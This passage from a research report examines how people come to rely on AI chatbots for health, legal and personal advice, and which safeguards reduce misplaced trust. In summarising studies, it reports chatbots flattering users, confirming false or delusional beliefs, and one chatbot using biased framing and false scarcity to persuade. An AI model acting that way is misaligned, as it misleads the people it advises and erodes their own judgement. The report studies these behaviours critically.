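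These are allegations, and the cases are still pending. The states' central claim is about how OpenAI described its product, so they could win without any court deciding that a chatbot owes its users the care that a doctor owes a patient. The private suits are more likely to raise that question, but each plaintiff must show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill or in distress.

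Utah has tried a different approach, giving an AI system some of a doctor's authority under supervision. Under a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The state had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

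The review gives the state an independent check on each early decision, which chatbot users rarely have. It can still miss uncommon mistakes. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 200, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients (0.995¹⁰⁰) and an 8% chance of seeing none among the first 500. Even after 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the true rate could be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but a system that decided whether sudden headaches could wait until morning would need a much longer trial.

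## How repeated reliance becomes dependence

Utah's reviewers check an AI's prescriptions one at a time, but some harms could build up over many conversations even if each answer were acceptable. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to reply to an angry message from his sister. The suggested reply works and saves him an evening of worry, so the next week he asks about his landlord, then about a mole on his arm, then about whether to change jobs. After a year he may have become dependent on the chatbot and feel unable to decide without asking it.

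Repeated reliance could become dependence through a loop, according to the usual explanation: saving effort on one decision makes the next harder to face alone. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this loop than for others.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Advice saves effort, so the person asks again | Randomised trials find growing attachment and reliance, mostly in what people report |
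| The person practises judgement less and gets worse at it | Randomised experiments on mathematics and reading, not on personal decisions |
| The person consults other people less | Randomised evidence of a change in preferences, but not of less time with others |
| Deciding alone becomes harder | Mixed: people give up sooner on some problems, but advice can raise their confidence |

None of the studies behind this table followed the same people round the whole loop.

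### Practising less

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while another worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

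Part of this gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could meet that threshold with GPT-5's help. In the second experiment, they screened people before giving anyone the chatbot. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

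In the second experiment, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same on an earlier test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who cared less about the task may have been more likely to ask for answers.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial by Bastani and colleagues that found a similar pattern. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who had GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it.

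It is hard to say how much of this applies to personal decisions. Fractions have right answers, and people get better at them with practice. Most people rarely decide whether to leave a job or accept a settlement, and they get poor feedback when they do, so they may have little skill to lose. The man with the angry sister is more at risk of losing a skill he used to practise often, such as writing difficult messages in his own words.

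There is less evidence that relying on AI reduces people's confidence than that it reduces their skill. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in themselves than people who received none. This counts against the idea that advice immediately makes people feel incapable. Advice may still leave them worse prepared, because someone can feel more capable after doing a task well with help and then do badly without it.

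### Asking other people less

A friend might tell the man that his sister has a point, so if he stops asking friends, he loses a check on the chatbot as well as company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot leads people to turn to friends less. In its longest experiment, 1,364 US adults either had no chatbot or discussed personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging one 12 times over three weeks.

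Users of the neutral chatbot were more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to the chatbot. The difference between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among users of the agreeable chatbot. These users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70) but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot were more likely to feel that they had discussed the problem enough.

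The shift towards the chatbot appeared early and then persisted without growing. A self-reinforcing loop should have made it grow, though three weeks may be too short to see this. The researchers also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement would matter more than it might in an ordinary week.

Records of real conversations contain little information about whom people would otherwise have asked. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support. The other 78% may have had no other support or may have seen no reason to mention it.

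### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

The largest study in this report of how people hand decisions over to AI in ordinary use comes from the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

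A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers measured the *potential* for each kind of harm:

- *Distorted beliefs*: the chatbot could lead the user to believe something false, for instance by confirming a suspicion it has no way to check.
- *Delegated value judgements*: the user leaves it to the chatbot to decide what is right or wrong, or what kind of person someone is.
- *Delegated actions*: the user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot, or has it write messages that they then send unchanged.

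They also recorded four *amplifying factors*, which might make harm more likely but are not harms themselves. These are the last four rows of the table, which combines approximate rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Confirming a delusion or making up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
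| Delegated actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | An acute crisis or a threat to the user's safety | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of who they are depends on the chatbot | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
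| Treating the AI as an authority | The user explicitly submits to its judgement | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Users treated the AI as an authority much less often than they delegated actions to it. Conversations with moderate or severe deference to its authority could make up at most about 4% of those that involved delegated actions. People seem to hand over decisions without saying that the chatbot knows best, which fits Nguyen's description of trust as an unquestioning attitude.

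About 5% of conversations about health and wellness had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher figures for both, and about 3% for legal and government topics. In an example from the summary, a user suspects a rare disease because of some common symptoms. The researchers would rate the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed this without caveats, and as none if it explained that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggested seeing a doctor.

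The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss most cases, because few people return to the same chat to report how things turned out.

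### What the conversations cannot settle

The 5% figure for health does not mean that one health conversation in 20 harmed someone. It is also a weak measure of dependence, because the researchers examined each conversation separately. A person could ask Claude what to do every morning, in a new chat each time, without any single chat looking worrying, and someone who writes "I can't get through my day without you" might only be having a bad day.

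The rarest categories are also sensitive to small classification errors. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings, and in a validation test more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 10,000 as severe for delegated actions, those errors would account for 60% of the cases rated severe. But the study also missed some real cases, because an earlier filter had removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed in.

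Anthropic sells Claude, defined the harms and controls the data, so it has opportunities to make its product look safe. But the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that descriptions written by the company's analysis tool can "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. The same tool described typical conversations in the disempowerment study, so those vivid examples warrant more caution than the rates.

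Anthropic has since given three outside groups limited access to this kind of data. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), by one of the groups, analysed 249,834 conversations and examined, among other things, how much control users kept. The groups saw only summaries of the conversations, and each worked from a separate random sample, so they could not follow a person over time either.

### Why users approved, and why the rates rose

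Claude users can rate conversations thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users may like being agreed with, as experiments on sycophancy suggest. They may also be relieved to hand over a hard decision, or the advice may have been good, since a conversation can be flagged without containing a mistake.

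Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted against their own values. This result was almost inevitable, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify such cases. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

Training models to earn higher ratings could make matters worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, which scores replies during training. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, so this preference model neither strongly rewarded such replies nor discouraged them.

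Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Personal topics became more common over that period, but the share also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, though it was too gradual for the release alone to explain. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

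The rise could have happened without any change in how people use Claude for advice. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with potential for harm and 500 complaints about basic errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 750, and the share with potential for harm rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number is still 50. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

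### Heavy use, loneliness and emotional dependence

Results from studies that follow people over time differ depending on whether the researchers or the users decided how much to chat. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, leaving them free to chat longer. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

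At the end of the month, people who had chosen to chat for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, and a bad month could cause both the loneliness and the chatting. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how using one affected people overall.

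The randomly assigned conditions made much less difference. One summary of the trial reports no significant effects from them, while the full paper reports that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. The paper's comparisons adjust for time spent chatting, which the assignment had changed (text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the more expressive voice 6.2). Adjusting for something the treatment affects can create a difference or hide one, so the small benefits of voice are uncertain.

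Other randomised studies also found little effect on people's social lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days, though with 183 participants it could have missed a modest one. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared two weeks of talking to a supportive chatbot with two weeks of texting a randomly chosen first-year student, and found that the chatbot did not bring the same benefits. The UK advice trial also found no lasting benefit to well-being.

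The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to showing reliance that grows with use. They asked participants whether they wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. On a 100-point scale, people assigned to personal topics scored 7 points higher than those assigned to politics after one week, and 10 points higher after four weeks. A chatbot gives more usable advice about someone's own life than about national policy, which could explain the initial gap but less easily explains why it grew.

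Personal conversations also raised people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future by 7.5 points, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. The researchers estimate that combining personal topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot led one extra person in 11 to grow sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. This sign does not establish that people were dependent, and nobody tested whether they found decisions harder to make alone.

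The longest studies were not randomised. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Those who remained more engaged spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

These links were weak. Using the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively went with spending about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and a one standard deviation difference in that time went with a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured all three at the follow-up, so less time with people may have led to more chatbot use, not the reverse. Only about 7% of continuing users described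 the chatbot as an adviser.

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) found signs that loneliness and social use of chatbots influence each other. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse.

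Heavy users are often worse off, but the trials do not show that a few minutes of use a day makes people lonely. They also cannot rule out harm from much heavier use, because participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

### Who is most exposed

People in crisis have the most to lose from bad advice and may be least able to question it. In the Claude study, the potential for harm rose with the user's vulnerability, and so did signs that harm had happened. The same model rated all three from the same transcript, so a generally troubling conversation may have scored high on each. Sharma and colleagues also note that safety should come before independence in an acute crisis. A chatbot that encouraged someone in danger to work out their own view could dangerously delay the help they need.

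Isolated people may be no easier to influence than others, but they have fewer chances to find out that they have been misled. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, the agreeable chatbot affected people with strong and weak social networks about equally. Among Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter involved people whose other support had collapsed. Most of the rest involved people who had some support, but with gaps, so people who are not alone can also become dependent.

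Young people are a concern mainly because many of them use chatbots and they are still learning skills that adults already have. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of US teenagers and over 20% of young adults used chatbots for personal support. A 14-year-old who has a chatbot write difficult messages may never learn to write them, while an adult who does the same may lose some of the skill. But apart from the school trial, the experiments in this section tested adults, so they cannot show that young people are more easily harmed.

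People without access to a professional are also exposed because they are less likely to have a mistake corrected, though for many of them the alternative is no advice at all. Anthropic found users telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

### When lasting reliance is harmful

Depending on a good source all one's life can be reasonable, as Hardwig's argument about experts implies. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. These people have lost a skill but can still get where they want to go.

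Even a loss of judgement can be worth accepting. Suppose someone decides well 70% of the time alone and 85% of the time with a chatbot, but after a year of using it would decide well only 60% of the time alone. They will still decide well more often than they did before using it if the chatbot is available for more than 40% of their decisions, since 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70. Most users have a chatbot available far more often than that.

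Suppose the chatbot gets worse without the user noticing, because the developer replaces the model or an advertiser starts to influence it, and it is now right only 65% of the time on this person's questions. They would have done better by never relying on it, but their own judgement has since declined and would now be right only 60% of the time. Reliance has become harmful because they have lost both the ability to notice the change and a good alternative. Someone who still compares the chatbot's answers with a doctor's or a friend's is much safer, even if they consult it every day.

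Accuracy is also not enough when a decision depends on what the person wants from life. The parent weighing up a promotion can sensibly always leave the tax calculation to a chatbot. But if they also let it decide how much their evenings with their children are worth, they may end up with a life they would not have chosen, even if every fact it gives them is correct and they never lose access to it.

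## Which safeguards reduce misplaced trust

A good safeguard makes people less likely to accept wrong advice without making them less likely to accept right advice. Many safeguards fail this test because they only make people more cautious in general, so people accept less of both. At the extreme, users who ignored everything a chatbot told them could not be misled by it or helped by it.

### General disclaimers

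Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three safeguards. They asked 400 US adults two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and had them estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered once, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good advice with bad.

One group saw GPT-4o's advice unchanged. Another saw it with a reminder to verify the information, because the chatbot might not have all the details of their situation. A third saw it with the words GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

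The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

| Task | Safeguard | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | None | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Logic | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
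| Logic | Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Logic | Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jars | None | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars | Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars | Highlighted words | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Jars | Answer only implied | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only one of the three safeguards that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed (*p* = 0.04). But the experiment made many comparisons and used only two logic questions, and the disclaimer made little difference with the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people learn to ignore a notice that never changes. The student experiment on legal advice described earlier found no clear effect from warnings.

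The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This fits the jar results well but fits the logic results poorly, because there the plainest warning changed behaviour in the right direction.

Bad advice was also far more common in this experiment than it is with current chatbots, which makes caution look better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot disagrees with its users 100 times and is right in 90 of those cases. At the rates for the logic questions, users with no safeguard would follow about 59 right answers and 6 wrong ones. With highlighted words they would follow about 47 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so the highlighting would prevent 2 bad decisions but also around 13 good ones. As the rule about when to check an answer implies, that could still be worthwhile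 if following a wrong answer did much more harm than missing a right one.

### How often chatbots still give medical disclaimers

Estimates of how often chatbots give medical disclaimers range from about 1% to almost 100%, mainly because researchers count different things. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) used a broader scale that included advice to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted explicit disclaimers and advice to see a professional separately in answers to mental health questions.

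| Study | Models | Said it was not a doctor, or similar | Advised seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou | One model from 2022 | 26.3% | Not counted |
| Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou | Models from 2025 | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues | Four models, July 2025 | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, lay users | 41 models, old and new | 14% | 95% |

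Explicit disclaimers have therefore become rare, but advice to see a professional has not. For mental health questions written as if by a patient, Flathers and colleagues found an explicit disclaimer in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, 2% of Claude Fable 5's and 40% of Grok 4.6's. The topic probably raised these rates, since the 2025 study found disclaimers in 12.6% of mental health answers but only 2.5% of answers about medication. Both studies tested the models outside their consumer apps, which may display a permanent notice.

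Language models seem less likely to include health disclaimers when they answer questions about images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but 28% of answers about images.

A disclaimer in every medical answer, which Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou want, would not help users identify which answers to doubt. This weakens the case for it. Disclaimers that appear in only some answers may not help either. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten imaginary eye emergencies, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that could have caused harm.

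### Warnings about specific risks

Warnings that describe what can go wrong might work better than a general notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on this with 500 US adults. The comparison group saw only the usual notice. Everyone else first read a series of cards, each describing one risk and illustrating it with an example health conversation. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some of the people who read them also read about why language models fail in these ways. All participants then read the same five conversations with a chatbot.

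The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information, which averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale with the cards and 3.13 with the usual notice. Describing health-specific risks lowered trust more than describing general ones, but explaining what causes the risks made no significant difference. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

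Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, though not for companionship.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for misplaced trust, partly because they lowered trust most among people who knew least about language models and had started out trusting chatbots the most. But participants did not have to accept or reject any advice, so the experiment cannot show whether their new level of trust was more accurate. If people trusted every answer less, they would also follow good advice less often, and participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues already left out correct suggestions.

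### Stated uncertainty

A warning can be more useful if it applies to one answer rather than to chatbots in general. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such warnings with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half of the answers began with first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while another group saw impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

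The first-person wording made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

Because the AI was right half the time, rejecting more of its answers at random would not have raised anyone's accuracy. The hedged wording must have reduced agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones, so it passes the test, although people still accepted some wrong answers. The difference is surprising because the researchers hedged right answers too. Perhaps doubt led people to look things up, which the rules allowed.

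Later work has been less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw uncertain words shaded in red.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
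|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the formats significantly improved accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. When people saw a score for each step, they clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let these people judge the answer without looking elsewhere, though they were not significantly more accurate.

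The two experiments expressed uncertainty differently, which may explain the results. A sentence that begins "I'm not sure" is hard to miss and easy to understand, whereas a percentage beside a reasoning step looks like the result of a check. The scores were also only as accurate as the model's estimates of its own reliability, which are often overconfident. Hedging would be more useful to users if chatbots did it mainly when they were wrong, and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models have some of the information needed to do this.

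### Answering first

People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. All participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did this, but without any other safeguard they still followed wrong advice on the logic questions 56% of the time. Answering first may help, but it is not enough on its own. The experiment could not measure any benefit because it had no group who saw the advice straight away. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which measures that force people to think reduced overreliance, though the effects varied between tasks and users.

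Withholding the chatbot's answer is a stronger way to make people think, but it can go wrong. When GPT-4o gave only the steps for estimating the number of beans and left the last calculation to participants, many apparently didn't do it. Participants followed good advice only 45% of the time, down from 80%, and could no longer tell it from bad advice.

Answering first gives little protection to someone who knows nothing about blood clots or contract law, because they can only guess. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, most unsure participants followed an adviser they knew had always been wrong, even though they had answered first. Someone without the relevant knowledge would probably do better to write down the facts, and what they would do without a chatbot, than to attempt a diagnosis, though this is a judgement and not a finding.

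### Training

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between replies that earn different rewards. The tutorial also shows how a model can learn to use emotional appeals. The 274 participants either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular reason, or favoured certain hotels in its recommendations.

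The tutorial reduced the odds that participants would agree to the chatbot's request (odds ratio 0.58, *p* = 0.045). In the untrained group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that asked for money without giving a reason. If the overall odds ratio applied there, training would lower this to about 22%. The true effect could be large or negligible, because the confidence interval was about 0.34 to almost 1. The payments were also imaginary.

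It is less clear whether training also made people reject good advice. Persuasion fell for the charity and the hotels as well as for the apparent scam, and Fan and colleagues accept that this looks like general resistance to persuasion. But refusing to donate is not a mistake, and the favoured hotel was not necessarily the right choice, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat correct advice about a symptom or a deadline.

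Trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained participants did (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7), which the researchers interpret as a sign of discernment. This could just as well count against the tutorial, because the chatbot often presented information in a biased way and created a false sense of scarcity. People who had learned to recognise manipulation should perhaps have trusted it less. The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings did not explain who resisted.

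### A second source

A second opinion can reduce misplaced trust where general caution fails, because it gives people evidence about a particular answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Comparing an answer with a second source may expose contradictions even when the answer itself is consistent.

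If two sources each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 18% of the time. When they do, each is equally likely to be right. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a person needs a third source that is better than the other two to decide which one to believe.

Looking things up does not always help. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more web pages did not get more answers right. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. These were hard questions, and ordinary searching may not settle them. A pharmacist who can see the patient's medicines, or an adviser who has read the contract, can help more than another general web page.

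### Questions, corrections and referrals from the chatbot

Developers can also reduce misplaced trust by making the chatbot behave more safely. Chatbots that questioned the user were considerably more accurate in Breda and colleagues' study of symptom interviews, though answering questions also affects the user.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. It might ask whether they wanted to install the smart lock themselves, then give an answer that respected that preference but missed the requirement to have the lock working within a week.

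People who had answered the AI's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors about the parts of the decision that the questions had covered.

Chatbots may still have good reason to ask questions. Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors whether or not the chatbot asked any, so asking could not prevent errors in their experiment. Suppose questions raise a chatbot's accuracy from 70% to 85%. Without questions, if users accept half of the wrong answers, they accept a wrong answer 15% of the time. With questions, only 15% of the answers are wrong, so users would have to accept every wrong answer to be misled as often.

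Chatbots can also correct a question that rests on a mistake. Flathers and colleagues found that the wording of a question affected how often models recommended deep brain stimulation, which involves surgery, for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They recommended it in 13% of answers to an open question about what to do, and in 95% of answers to a question about whether any procedures would help, although they rated it a poor first choice when asked to score it. Most of the answers in the second group recommended it only for illness that had not responded to other treatment. A reader who overlooks that restriction could think surgery is a normal next step, so it would be safer to put the correction first.

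People sometimes accept being contradicted, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But *FIGS* found that a chatbot that corrects users more readily may also fail to support some who are right.

For urgent cases, the most important safeguard may be referring the user to a person. All four models tested by Reis and colleagues rightly gave more urgent referrals for more urgent questions, but three also told most people with low-urgency problems to see a professional. Users may stop noticing this advice if nearly every answer includes it. Models would help more by telling users where to go and how soon, though the study examined only the models' answers, not what patients did afterward.

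### A routine for one medical and one legal question

Someone with a sudden headache that is the worst of their life should call for emergency help instead of asking a chatbot. For less urgent questions, the following steps combine some of the better safeguards, though nobody has tested them together.

Suppose the retired bus driver wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen for his sore knee.

1. **Rule out an emergency.** If the knee is hot and swollen and he has a fever, or he cannot put weight on it after a fall, he should get medical help at once. (Judgement, based on ordinary medical advice.)
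2. **Give the full picture.** He should type in his age, when the pain began, any history of ulcers or kidney trouble, and every medicine he takes, copied from the packets. Users in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out details that mattered.
3. **Start with an open question.** He should ask what the chatbot recommends for the knee, and then ask about ibuprofen. Flathers and colleagues found that narrow questions drew out more poor first choices. But they also drew out good options that open questions had missed, so he should ask both. He should also ask what else the chatbot needs to know, because questioning users improved accuracy in Breda and colleagues' study.
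4. **Check the claim that could hurt him.** NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* recommends judging advice by what happens if the user follows it. Here, the dangerous claim is that ibuprofen is safe with his other medicines. A pharmacist can check this in a few minutes. (The choice of claim and of pharmacist is judgement.)
5. **Know when to stop.** If he takes a blood thinner, or the pharmacist disagrees with the chatbot, he should not take ibuprofen until a doctor or pharmacist has cleared it. If he has already taken some and has black stools or vomits blood, he needs emergency care. (Judgement.)

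Now suppose the homeowner in England wants to withhold her second payment because the builder's brickwork is uneven.

1. **State the place, the dates and the contract terms.** Her right to withhold money depends on all three. She should leave out admissions and anything her lawyer has written to her, in case the builder's lawyers obtain the conversation. (Applying the American rulings on this to England is a judgement.)
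2. **Ask for the builder's side.** She should ask what the builder would say in reply and which facts would defeat her case. Chatbots often side with the user, as Cheng and colleagues found, but whether this question corrects the problem is a judgement.
3. **Check whether the contract lets her withhold this payment.** The Which? test found a chatbot giving risky advice on exactly this point. She should read the payment clause herself and then take it to Citizens Advice or a solicitor. Asking another chatbot would be a weaker check, because it may make the same mistake. (The choice of adviser is judgement.)
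4. **Stop before doing anything she cannot take back.** She should speak to a solicitor before she sends a letter refusing to pay, signs a settlement or lets a deadline pass, and as soon as any court papers arrive. If she cannot afford one, she should ask Citizens Advice about free legal help while there is still time to use it. (Judgement.)
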